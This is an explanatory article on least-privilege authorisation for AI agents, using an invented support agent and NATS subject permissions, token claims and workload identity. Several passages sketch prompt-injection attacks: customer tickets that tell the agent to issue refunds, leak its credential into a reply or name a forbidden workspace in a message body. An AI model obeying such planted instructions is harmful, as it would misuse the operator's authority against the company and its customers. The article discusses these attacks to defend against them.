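# Least-privilege authorisation for AI agents: identities, workspaces and NATS subject permissions

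## AI agents, least privilege and the NATS message bus

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools or sending messages. Companies use agents to sort support tickets or search internal records. To do this, an agent needs access to the systems that hold the tickets and records, so it needs some of the authority of the person it works for. Deciding how much authority to give it, and enforcing that limit, is a problem of access control, which computer scientists first worked on for shared computers.

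NATS is an open-source message bus, a server or group of servers that passes messages between programs. It can restrict which messages each program may send and receive, so an operator can limit an agent to the messages its job requires.

For example, an invented company called Acme has two workspaces, billing and research. A workspace is a bounded set of data, members and agents inside an organisation. Dana is an editor in billing, where she can change records and issue refunds, and a viewer in research, where she can only read. Her agent, triage7, works for her in billing with the role of triager. It reads each new ticket, looks up the customer in the billing ledger and drafts a reply for Dana. It has no work to do in research. Although Dana can issue refunds, triage7 must never issue one, however persuasive the ticket is.

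### Identity, authority and least privilege

A system that controls access must establish who is connecting and, separately, what that party may do. NATS's *Security Deep Dive* calls these steps authentication and authorisation, the standard terms. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising means granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any party that can hold authority, whether a person, a service or an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder also called the principal the unit of accountability, because the system can trace an action only to the identity that performed it.

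If Dana gives triage7 her own login, authentication succeeds and establishes Dana as the principal. Under per-user access control, where a system decides every request by the rights of the person behind it, the agent can then issue refunds in billing and read all of research, and the logs will record these actions as Dana's.

The rule against this arrangement comes from the same 1975 paper. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should run with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. The main reason is that an accident or error can then damage only what the program can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder added that fewer privileged programs then interact, which makes improper use less likely, and that fewer programs need auditing when a privilege is misused. Because the principle covers programs, it applies directly to triage7.

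Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, access should start from nothing and the rules should list what a principal may do. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through, and nobody may notice. For triage7, this means granting only the few actions a triager needs. If Acme instead granted everything in billing and then forbade refunds, the agent could still do whatever else Acme forgot to forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all their principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be sound.

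### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds. A program can still misuse authority it properly holds by using it for the wrong party. The standard account of this failure is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on the language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing information. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and Tymshare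 lost its billing information.

Hardy pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong later, when the compiler gained its licence. From then on the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for a given file. The compiler was a confused deputy, which is a program that has broad authority and is induced to act by a party without that authority.

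A narrower licence that let the compiler write only to the statistics file would have saved the billing information. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the destination, and Hardy noted that this file needed protection too. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler would not need its own licence to write to it.

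### Why agents strain ordinary permissions

triage7 is in much the same position as the compiler. Its input comes from customers, who have no authority over Acme's ledger, and it acts with authority that comes from Acme. A customer could add a line to an ordinary complaint telling whatever software handles the ticket to refund the last six invoices. This is prompt injection: text in an agent's input that makes it follow instructions its user did not give.

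The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a user enters database commands into a form field. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the comparison misleads developers (Mitchell, 2025, *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*). Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes several countermeasures, such as detecting attacks and training models to rank instructions above data, and treats them all as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. The agency prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms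 Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes its view that it is "very possible" nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem.

That is a judgement, and research on countermeasures continues, but an operator can still plan around it. If triage7 may some day follow instructions in a hostile ticket, the limit on refunds has to be enforced outside the model, by a component that ticket text cannot influence. Hardy's caveat about the statistics file applies here too. triage7 needs ledger lookups, so a hostile ticket could still make it look up the wrong customer even if it is banned from issuing refunds.

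It is also harder to decide which permissions an agent needs. An administrator can work out what a conventional program needs from the calls in its code. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, observe that an agent plans its actions while it runs, so the plan is often incomplete when somebody authorises it. Two routes to the same goal can need different permissions. In their example, an assistant told to prepare a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but only the second discloses the records to another party. Completing a task is therefore poor evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

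Agents also work quickly and often unsupervised. Dana reads each ticket before she issues a refund, and the tenth odd request in a morning would probably make her stop. An agent with the same permission could process the overnight queue before she arrives. Zhou and Zhang add that work can continue after the conditions that justified it have changed: a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, and a second agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan.

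Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US have issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NSA, 2026). CISA (2026), the US civilian agency among them, links the autonomy of agentic AI systems to gaps in accountability and to privilege escalation, in which a program gains more authority than its operator intended. According to TechInformed, privilege is one of the guidance's five risk areas, and some agent systems can create further agents for subtasks without continuous human intervention.

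### One message on NATS

When a customer submits a ticket, Acme's helpdesk program publishes a message to the NATS server on the subject `ws.billing.tickets.new`. A subject is a name that serves as the message's address. The server sends a copy to triage7, which has already subscribed to that subject, and to any other program with a matching subscription. According to NATS's *Subjects*, publishers and subscribers need no information about each other's location or even existence. The helpdesk therefore can't control who reads its tickets, which only a limit on subscribing can do.

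Dots divide a subject into parts called tokens. Acme's subjects start with `ws`, for workspace, followed by the workspace's name, the kind of thing and the action. The server attaches no meaning to these tokens, and nobody has to register a subject before using it. Subjects are case-sensitive and cannot contain spaces. NATS reserves names that begin with `$` for its own functions, and `_INBOX` for replies.

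A subscriber can use a wildcard to match many subjects at once. NATS's *Subjects & wildcards* defines two wildcards. The asterisk (`*`) matches exactly one token, in any position, and `>` matches one or more tokens but can appear only at the end.

| Pattern | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| `ws.billing.tickets.*` | `ws.billing.tickets.new` | `ws.billing.tickets.new.urgent` |
| `ws.*.tickets.new` | `ws.billing.tickets.new` and `ws.research.tickets.new` | `ws.tickets.new` |
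| `ws.billing.ledger.*` | `ws.billing.ledger.lookup` and `ws.billing.ledger.refund` | `ws.billing.ledger` |
| `ws.billing.>` | every subject below `ws.billing`, at any depth | `ws.billing` |

Permissions use the same patterns. NATS's *Security* describes them as rules that state which subjects each NATS user may publish to and which it may subscribe to. A NATS user is the identity under which a connection enters the system. A publisher must name one complete subject, but its permission to publish may contain a wildcard, which can grant more access than intended. For example, an operator who grants triage7 `ws.billing.ledger.*` to save a line also gives it access to refunds. The pattern `ws.billing.>` is broader still and covers every billing subject, including any that Acme adds later.

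Operators have to set these limits themselves. NATS does not require authentication by default, and without permissions any program can subscribe to `>` and read every message in its account, which is the isolated set of subjects its connection belongs to.

### Requests, replies and stored messages

A ledger lookup needs an answer, and publishing goes only one way. NATS's *Request-reply* shows how a client gets the answer by using publish and subscribe twice:

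1. The client library inside triage7 makes up a fresh subject under the prefix `_INBOX`, with a random ending, and subscribes to it.
2. It publishes the question on `ws.billing.ledger.lookup` and attaches the inbox subject to the message.
3. The ledger service, which subscribes to `ws.billing.ledger.lookup`, reads the question and publishes its answer on the inbox subject.
4. The server delivers the answer to triage7.

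The library subscribes once per connection to a pattern such as `_INBOX.<connection>.*` and gives each request its own last token, so one subscription can serve thousands of open requests. The server reports "no responders" at once if no program is subscribed to the request's subject. If the ledger service is just slow, triage7 waits for a reply until its own time limit runs out.

A lookup needs two permissions, one to publish the request and one to subscribe to the reply. If an operator lets every program subscribe to `_INBOX.>`, each can read replies meant for the others. NATS lets a program use its own inbox prefix, so the operator can allow it to subscribe to replies under that prefix only.

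Core NATS delivers a message at most once, and only to subscribers connected at the time, so triage7 would miss any ticket that came in while it was offline. JetStream stores messages on the server and can deliver them later or replay them, according to NATS's *JetStream*.

In *What's old is new*, a post on the NATS project's own blog, Connolly (2026) argues that agents need what other distributed programs need: to find one another, exchange messages across clouds and frameworks, wait for long requests without blocking, and notice when a peer disappears. The post introduces a protocol for agents on NATS that relies entirely on accounts, users and subject permissions for security, and leaves strong agent identity for a later version. Acme would have to supply agent identity and permissions itself.

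For triage7 the permissions come to a short list.

| What triage7 does | Operation on NATS | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reads new tickets | Subscribe | `ws.billing.tickets.new` |
| Looks up a customer in the ledger | Publish a request | `ws.billing.ledger.lookup` |
| Receives the ledger's answer | Subscribe | its own inbox |
| Writes a draft for Dana | Publish | `ws.billing.drafts.triage7` |

Dana's list includes `ws.billing.ledger.refund`, but the list for her agent, triage7, does not. The server can apply the two lists correctly only if Dana and triage7 connect as different principals.

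## Giving an agent an identity of its own

Acme can connect triage7 to its systems in four ways. It can give triage7 Dana's login, put all its agents on one service account, register triage7 as its own principal, or issue triage7 a new identity each time it starts a task.

| How the agent presents itself | Name in the log | What a stolen credential gives | What Acme can revoke alone |
|---|---|---|---|
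| Dana's own credential | Dana | Everything Dana can do, in both workspaces | Nothing short of Dana's own access |
| Shared service account | The account | Everything that any of the agents needs | The account, which stops every agent |
| One identity per agent | triage7 | triage7's permissions | triage7 |
| One identity per session or task | triage7 and the session | That session's permissions, often for minutes | That session |

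Some companies use a variant of the first arrangement in which the agent temporarily takes on the user's role instead of holding her password. The AWS guidance *Agent identity and permission management* lists this as a common mistake, because the agent gets all the user's permissions for the whole session and the audit trail no longer distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's.

A shared service account usually relies on an API key, a long random string that every agent presents. AWS warns that one leak exposes every agent that holds the key until someone replaces every copy. The account's permissions also tend to grow. If Acme adds an agent that reads research files, the shared account needs access to them, and triage7 gets it too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls static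 API keys an antipattern for agents. Such keys carry no identity, usually last a long time and work for anyone who copies them.

Giving each agent its own identity fixes most of this. But if several people can give triage7 work, a log entry that names only triage7 does not show whom it was working for. Kasselman and colleagues therefore want each audit record to include both the agent and the user it acts for, along with the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests.

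Giving each session its own identity further limits the damage from a stolen credential and the disruption from revoking one, but Acme has to issue these identities automatically, and a log full of one-off names is hard to read. The practical solution is to keep triage7 as a stable name and attach a session identifier to it.

### Delegation and impersonation

There are good and bad ways to put Dana's name into the agent's credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, published by the IETF as RFC 8693 in January 2020) defines the standard terms for the difference. OAuth 2.0 is the protocol that lets a person allow one service to use another on her behalf, for example when a calendar app reads her flight bookings. RFC 8693 adds a way to exchange one token for another.

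Under impersonation, the agent gets Dana's rights within a defined context, and a service that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. Even if the token is narrow or expires quickly, the log still shows Dana. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, so the service can identify triage7 as the agent acting and Dana as the person who gave it some of her rights.

A program requests a token from an authorisation server. The request must include a `subject_token`, which identifies the person on whose behalf the program is asking. It may also include an `actor_token`, which identifies the party that will act. In the RFC's example, a request with only a `subject_token` produces impersonation. If the request includes both, the server can issue a token that names both parties, provided local policy allows it. Dana's token can carry a `may_act` claim that names triage7,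 and the server can check that claim before it lets the agent act for her.

For triage7 the result could be a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of claims that a server can check without asking the issuer. A claim is a statement about a principal. These are the contents of an invented one:

```json
{
  "iss": "acme-identity",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "triage7" },
  "aud": "acme-nats",
  "iat": 1791360000,
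  "exp": 1791360600,
  "jti": "t-48213"
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, Acme's identity service. The receiving server uses this service's public key to check the signature.
- `sub` is the party whose authority is in use, here Dana. It is short for "subject", which in JWTs has nothing to do with the subjects of NATS messages.
- `act` is the actor, the party that is using Dana's authority. Its own `sub` identifies triage7.
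- `aud` is the audience, the service meant to accept the token. Other services should reject it.
- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token runs from 08:00 to 08:10 UTC on 7 October 2026.
- `jti` is a unique identifier for the token, which Acme can write to a log without storing the token itself.

Acme can add role and workspace claims to these. The signature makes any change to a claim detectable, but it does not hide the contents, which anyone holding the token can decode. In its plain form, this is also a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it.

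The `act` claim protects Acme only if the receiving service reads it. A service that checks only `sub` will treat the request as Dana's and allow a refund. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, but a carelessly written service can ignore the actor, and the token will still pass every signature check.

Similarly, revoking Dana's original token does not automatically revoke the one triage7 received, because the exchange happens once and creates no lasting link between the two. Unless Acme builds a way to pass on the revocation, triage7's token works until it expires, which is a good reason to limit its lifetime to ten minutes.

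### Auth0 and Claude Tag

Auth0 and Anthropic both document tokens made for agents. Auth0, which runs login services for other companies' applications, describes its version in *Agent Identity in Tokens* and offers it as an Early Access feature. Anthropic's Claude Tag, which is in public beta, puts the Claude model to work in Slack channels. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* lists the claims Claude Tag presents to outside systems.

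| | Auth0, user logs in | Auth0, agent acts alone | Claude Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The user | The agent | The agent |
| `act` | The agent | Absent | Absent |
| Permissions in the token | `scope` | `scope` | None |
| Lifetime | One hour in the example | One hour in the example | Ten minutes |

The first column matches the token for triage7. Auth0 also adds a `sub_profile` claim, which labels the party in `sub` or `act` as a user, an AI agent, a service or an application. Customers have to switch this on for each receiving service. Before doing so, Auth0 advises them to review how their services read `sub`, because some may assume it always holds a user.

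The second column fits work that nobody has asked for in person, such as a scheduled job. An agent clearing tickets at 3 a.m. can work in its own name, or it can keep acting for Dana on a login that Auth0 lets it refresh. Auth0 does not support refreshing a token that the agent got by exchanging Dana's token.

In a Claude Tag token, `sub` combines the customer's organisation ID with an agent ID, and each agent belongs to one Slack channel. Deleting and recreating the channel produces a new agent with a new ID. Anthropic signs tokens for every customer as the same issuer, so a valid signature proves only that Anthropic issued the token. The receiving system has to check whose agent it is, which standard software libraries do not do by default. Anthropic recommends accepting only agents on an exact list. The minimum check is that the agent belongs to the customer's organisation, but this also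 accepts agents from any channels created later.

Nobody can revoke a Claude Tag token before it expires. When an administrator disconnects a gateway, Claude Tag stops using the gateway at once, but tokens already issued remain valid for up to ten minutes. Claude Tag also reuses each token for about five minutes of requests, so the `jti` in a gateway's log identifies a short stretch of activity rather than a single request.

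The bigger difference from Auth0's login token is that a Claude Tag token contains nothing about the person behind the request. If Acme gave triage7 one, the ledger service could deny triage7 permission to make refunds, because the token identifies the agent. But the service could not distinguish Dana's requests from those of a colleague in the same channel who has no right to see the ledger. Everyone in the channel would in effect share the agent's permissions, unless another component separated them first. That may be acceptable where all members of a channel have the same rights.

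### Proposals and standards

Auth0's and Anthropic's tokens go to services that a customer has set up to receive them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) wanted outside services, too, to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

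Their design extends OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on top of OAuth, and uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token a person gets when she logs in. The second describes the agent, with a unique identifier and, if useful, its capabilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the person signs herself. It references the other two, for example by their hashes, limits what the agent may do, and includes an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. A service that receives it checks the signature and both references before granting access.

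A description of an agent's abilities can matter as much as its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had all of a doctor's abilities and includes a specialist's video assessment in the records it sends. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without using the video. It adds a standard caveat, but the doctor overlooks it and risks a bad treatment decision. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitation, it could have requested human review.

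In this scheme, the user's signature is direct evidence that Dana authorised the agent, whereas with Auth0's format a service has to trust the issuer. But Dana would need a signing key, which a normal login does not require, and Acme would have to protect that key. The extra evidence is probably not worth the trouble inside one company that already trusts its own identity service.

IETF participants have mostly tried to reuse what exists. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, treat an agent as a workload, a running program like any other, and propose no new protocol. The third revision of their draft is dated July 2026. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted their individual draft as a working-group draft. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, but it does not make the text a standard.

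There is still no agreement on which claim in a token should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id`, the claim that OAuth already uses for the program requesting access, and the user in `sub`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft from April that Auth0 has adopted, uses `act` for the agent. McGuinness objects that `client_id` identifies a registration with the authorisation server, so a service has to infer who is acting. This matters for Acme because a service written for one convention may overlook the agent in a token that follows the other.

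The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST (2026) asked organisations how they use agents, which standards they follow and how they handle identification, authorisation and auditing. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session description from an identity industry conference, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still describes a demonstration project as a possibility, and the center is accepting further comments on a rolling basis.

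The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on identity management for AI. W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* expects to coordinate with it. The foundation's existing specifications may matter more to Acme for now. Kasselman and colleagues use its Shared Signals Framework to notify services that a session has been revoked or become riskier, and its CIBA protocol to ask a user for approval on her phone while the agent waits.

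### Proving identity without a stored secret

To get any of these tokens, triage7 must first prove its identity to the issuer. If it does so with a password in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can still get fresh tokens as triage7.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely deployed standard that avoids this. It gives each workload a name made up of a trust domain, such as `acme`, and a path, such as `billing/triage7`. A workload proves its right to the name by what the surrounding system can observe about it. With SPIRE, a common implementation, this works roughly as follows:

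1. When triage7 starts, its process connects to an identity service on the same machine. It presents no password.
2. The identity service asks the operating system which process opened the connection. It can then ask the platform that started the process for details, such as the container it runs in and the account it runs under.
3. The service compares these facts with a rule that Acme wrote in advance, for example that a program running under the billing triager's account is triage7.
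4. If they match, the service gives the process a short-lived credential and renews it before it expires.

Kasselman and colleagues describe the same sequence in general terms and add that riskier deployments may demand several independent kinds of evidence, such as proof from the hardware or a measurement of the software. The credential can be a certificate or a JWT. With a certificate, triage7 must also show that it holds the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. The JWT is a bearer token, protected against theft mainly by its short lifetime.

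Acme now has no long-lived password to protect for triage7, but it must protect the rules and the platform. Anyone who can start a program under the triager's account can obtain triage7's identity. The evidence also covers only which program is running and where. If a hostile ticket has taken over the model's decisions, the process is still triage7 and will pass every check.

### Keeping the credential away from the model

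Someone who steals a short-lived credential can still use it until it expires. If triage7's model can read files or settings in its own environment, a customer could write a ticket that gets it to paste the credential into a draft reply. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that the language model must have no access to the agent's credentials or its tools' credentials. The agent's ordinary code can use them, but they must never appear in the text that the model reads or writes.

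Two agent platforms, x1agent and Vexa, document ways to build this. Both accounts are the projects' own design descriptions, not results of outside tests.

x1agent runs on Kubernetes, a system for running software in isolated containers. Each session gets two containers. One runs the agent and its language model, and the project treats it as untrusted. The other, called a sidecar, is a small compiled program with no language model in it. According to x1agent's *Security Model*, the agent receives only a session identifier and a local address at which to reach the sidecar. When it needs something from outside, it asks the sidecar, which fetches the user's token, makes the call and discards the token.

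A session starts with no permissions. If the agent needs to read a calendar, the sidecar shows the user a consent dialogue, and her approval covers only that session, user and kind of access. To keep one user's approvals from carrying over to another person in the same conversation, the sidecar also tracks whose message the agent is answering, information that a Claude Tag token leaves out.

According to its security page, x1agent places keys to the model provider and credentials for individual tool servers in the agent container as environment variables. Kubernetes limits each container to the secrets chosen for it, but a hijacked agent could still expose those. The overview page's claim that the container receives no secrets at all is therefore too broad, although it holds for user tokens and the platform's signing keys.

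Vexa's design starts from runs that no person launches directly, such as an overnight scheduled job or one triggered by an incoming email. According to Vexa's *Identity &amp; trust*, whatever launches the run must first prove that somebody authorised it, using either a user's login session or a signed grant that a user gave earlier. Vexa's identity service then issues a short-lived signed dispatch token for that run. The agent carries this token but does not enforce it. The storage service reads it to decide which workspaces to make available and whether the agent may write to them.

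Vexa puts a gateway between the agent and each tool's service. The gateway uses RFC 8693 to exchange the agent's SPIFFE identity for a token that works with only that tool, and makes the call with credentials that the agent never sees. Every event in the run carries a dispatch identifier, which an auditor can use to find the user, the launcher and the permitted scope. This is the stable name plus session identifier that Acme would want for triage7's logs. Vexa uses the full arrangement on Kubernetes; in development, it replaces SPIFFE with a secret tied to the token.

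Neither design stops an agent from misusing a credential that it cannot see. triage7 can still ask the sidecar or the gateway to do the wrong thing, and that component then risks becoming a confused deputy. SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, addresses this by tying the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches. This is safer than approving a whole category of actions, but Dana would soon tire of confirming every ledger lookup.

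It also matters whose credential the trusted component holds. When x1agent's sidecar uses Dana's token, the token itself may permit a refund, and in that case only the sidecar's own checks can prevent one. If Acme's sidecar instead connected to NATS as triage7, the server would refuse the refund even if the sidecar wrongly allowed it.

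## How role and workspace claims limit an agent

The NATS server needs a list of what triage7 may do in order to refuse a refund. Acme's identity service can add two claims to each agent's token, instead of Acme writing a list by hand for every agent, which would mean twenty identical lists for twenty triagers. For triage7, the claims are `"role": "triager"` and `"workspace": "billing"`.

The role determines what kind of action the agent may take, and the workspace determines where it may act. Other access systems separate these two limits in the same way. In Mesh's *Role-Based Access Control*, for instance, roles define which operations a user can perform, and groups define which resources they can reach.

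Neither the role claim nor the workspace claim limits an agent enough on its own. If triage7's token contained only the role, the agent's permissions would be `ws.*.tickets.new`, `ws.*.ledger.lookup` and `ws.*.drafts.triage7`. Acme's research workspace also has tickets, from study participants, and a ledger of what Acme pays them. triage7 could read both, although it has no work in that workspace.

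If the token contained only the workspace, the permission would be `ws.billing.>`, which would keep triage7 out of research but include `ws.billing.ledger.refund`. A customer who got a hostile instruction past the model could then obtain a refund.

### Who signs the claims

A claim limits an agent only if the agent cannot choose its value. The identity service must take the role from its own record of the agent triage7, check its own membership list to confirm that triage7 belongs to the workspace, and then sign both claims. If the service signed whatever workspace the agent asked for, the agent could get a validly signed claim for any workspace.

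The NATS server does not interpret Acme's role and workspace claims, so a trusted service has to read them, work out the matching subject permissions and add a second signature, on a NATS credential that carries those permissions. NATS's *Decentralized authentication* explains that the server accepts a user credential only if it was signed with a key belonging to the NATS account. An agent holds no such key, so it cannot issue its own credential. At Acme, the identity service issues both the claims and the permissions.

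A service should take the workspace from a message's subject, which the server checks against the agent's permissions. A workspace named in the body doesn't prove that the agent may use it, because the server ignores the body and triage7's model writes it, partly from text that customers wrote. Suppose triage7 publishes a request on `ws.billing.ledger.lookup`, which it has permission to do, with `"workspace": "research"` in the body. The server delivers the request. If the ledger service then uses the body to decide which records to open, triage7 gets research data with a billing permission, which makes the ledger service a confused deputy.

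### Four limits at once

Role and workspace are two of four limits. triage7 works for Dana, so it should not be able to do anything she can't, and most tasks need only part of what a role allows. The agent's effective authority, E, is whatever all four limits permit:

**E = U ∩ R ∩ W ∩ T**

U is the set of actions the user may take, R the actions the agent's role allows, W the actions inside the workspace, and T the actions the task needs. The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action is in E only if it is in all four sets. Adding another limit can therefore shrink E but never enlarge it.

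Take a ticket from a customer who says Acme charged her twice. She also takes part in a study and thinks one charge was a mix-up with her study payment. Whoever estimates the task might conclude that it needs both ledgers and a refund. The sets are then:

- U (Dana) = {billing read, billing lookup, billing draft, billing refund, research read, research lookup}
- R (triager, in any workspace) = {billing read, billing lookup, billing draft, research read, research lookup, research draft}
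- W (billing) = {billing read, billing lookup, billing draft, billing refund}
- T (this ticket) = {billing read, billing lookup, billing draft, billing refund, research lookup}

Intersecting U with R removes the refund, because a triager cannot issue one, and the research draft, because Dana is only a viewer there. Intersecting the result with W removes the two remaining research actions. All the actions that are left are also in T, so:

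E = {billing read, billing lookup, billing draft}

triage7 cannot finish this task alone, and that is intended. It can draft a reply that recommends a refund, and Dana can issue the refund herself and check the research ledger.

If the task is only to sort tickets by language, T has no ledger lookup, so neither does E. Sam, a colleague, can read tickets and write drafts but may not see the ledger. If the request comes from him, U has no lookup, so he cannot use triage7 to read the ledger. This works only if triage7 connects with separate permissions for Sam and Dana, because the server cannot distinguish their requests on a shared connection.

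On NATS, E gives triage7 a short list of permissions for tickets, lookups and drafts. The issuer separately adds permission to read triage7's inbox, because Dana has no right to read it. A strict intersection would remove this permission, and the agent would never receive an answer.

### Why the allow list gives a union

Some systems get an intersection of permissions by running one check after another. Ascending's *RBAC & Scope System Design* describes a registry that first checks whether the user's token covers the requested operation, then whether the user has access to the particular resource, and requires both checks to pass.

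An ordinary NATS permission has one allow list for publishing and one for subscribing, and the entries in each list are alternatives. A subject that matches any entry passes. Suppose a developer translates each claim into its own entries and puts them all in the publish list:

```
ws.*.ledger.lookup       (from the role)
ws.*.drafts.triage7      (from the role)
ws.billing.>             (from the workspace)
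```

Each line is a fair translation of its claim, but together they permit everything in either set (the union, R ∪ W). The developer added the workspace claim to restrict triage7, but it gave the agent more permissions. The agent can now issue refunds in billing and look up study participants in research.

The issuer therefore has to compute the intersection before it signs. For two subject patterns, it can compare them token by token from the left:

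1. If both tokens are the same word, keep it.
2. If one is `*`, keep the other.
3. If they are different words, the patterns have nothing in common, so discard the pair.
4. If one pattern has reached `>`, copy the rest of the other, which must be at least one token.
5. If one pattern ends before the other in any other way, discard the pair.

For `ws.*.ledger.lookup` and `ws.billing.>`, this gives `ws`, then `billing`, then `ledger.lookup`. With several patterns on each side, the issuer compares every pair and keeps all the results. The publish list for triage7 comes out as it should:

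```
ws.billing.ledger.lookup
ws.billing.drafts.triage7
```

Acme could instead allow the role's patterns and deny the other workspaces, since a denial overrides an allowance. But it would have to add a denial each time somebody created a workspace. Denials have also failed in practice. NATS's *Subscribe Authz Bypass via Wildcard-Overlap* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a user with a wildcard subscription receive messages on denied subjects. A narrow allow list does not depend on the server enforcing denials correctly.

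If the intersection is empty, so that triage7 may publish nothing, the issuer must explicitly deny `>` or refuse the connection. An empty allow list would leave publishing unrestricted because, as NATS's *Authorization* warns, the server treats it as no list at all.

Hanel's *Adding templates to scoped signing key user permis*, a change to the NATS server's code, lets operators write permission patterns with blanks that the server fills from a credential's name or tags. If a tag is missing, the server drops the allow rule that needed it. Hanel's follow-up, *fix signing key template processing dropping allow*, adds a denial of `>` to compensate for the dropped rule.

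The same templates can give too much access to a principal who belongs to several workspaces. When a pattern has two blanks, the server fills them with every combination of values. In Hanel's test, two values for one tag and three for another produce six subjects. Suppose Dana is an editor in billing and a viewer in research, but her token lists her roles and workspaces separately. The combinations would then include editor in research, a role she doesn't have. To prevent this, each role has to stay attached to the workspace where it applies.

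### Three mappings from claims to permissions

NVIDIA's DSX Exchange and a design from Dataverket both turn claims into NATS permissions. Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running agents, maps roles to its own kind of permissions. They differ most in whether an operator writes out the combinations in advance or software computes them.

DSX Exchange carries messages between building-management equipment and software clients, including agents. When a client connects, the NATS server uses a feature called auth callout to pass the client's credentials to an external service. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication*, if the client is a program with a workload identity, this service verifies its token and compares five claims (tenant, region, service, partition and role) with a list of rules. If all five exactly match a rule, that rule sets the account and the subjects the client may use. In NVIDIA's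 example, a program with the role `svid-test` in `tenant-1` may publish and subscribe to `svid.test.>`.

An operator who writes such a rule works out R ∩ W by hand. Claim values never become part of a subject. Omitting a claim does not act as a wildcard, so a rule without a role matches only tokens without a role. If Acme had five roles and twenty workspaces, it would need up to a hundred rules. The rules also have no term for a user or a task, so an agent that works for both Dana and Sam would have the same permissions for each.

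NVIDIA documents the exact match as a working feature, with configuration settings and counters for failed attempts. It appears to be recent, because an earlier version of NVIDIA's page does not include it. Clients that use ordinary OAuth tokens still get their permissions from a single identifier, with no separate role or tenant.

Dataverket's *OIDC-to-NATS Authorization Gateway*, which is for a platform that hosts services for many customer organisations, computes the combination instead. A token lists the holder's roles by project and, under each role, the organisations where it applies. The gateway produces one set of permissions for each combination of project, organisation and role that the token actually contains, so it would not mistakenly make Dana an editor in research.

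For a customer, each permission has the form `*.{orgId}.{projectId}.*.*.<suffix>`, where the role determines the suffix. By default a viewer gets `qry.>`, which covers queries, and a member also gets `cmd.resource.>`, which covers commands on resources. Because one pattern contains the organisation, project and suffix, a subject must match all three. For triage7, the equivalent would be putting `ws.billing.` in front of each suffix that a triager needs.

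Services can define their own suffixes for each role. For example, a storage service might let members create and delete buckets. The platform's manager accepts only suffixes that begin with `cmd`, `qry` or `evt`, and the fixed start of the pattern confines them to the service's project.

Acme would be troubled that every project has the same three roles (admin, member and viewer) and that the gateway treats people and programs alike. If Acme registered triage7 as a member, the agent would have the same permissions as every human member of that project. The platform's own staff and programs also get a wildcard in place of the organisation in their permissions, so an agent run by the provider could act on that project's subjects for every customer. Services do no further checks because the design treats the arrival of a message as proof of authorisation.

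Dataverket presents all this as a design. It names source files for the gateway and its policy store, so some code may exist, but it reports no deployment or test results.

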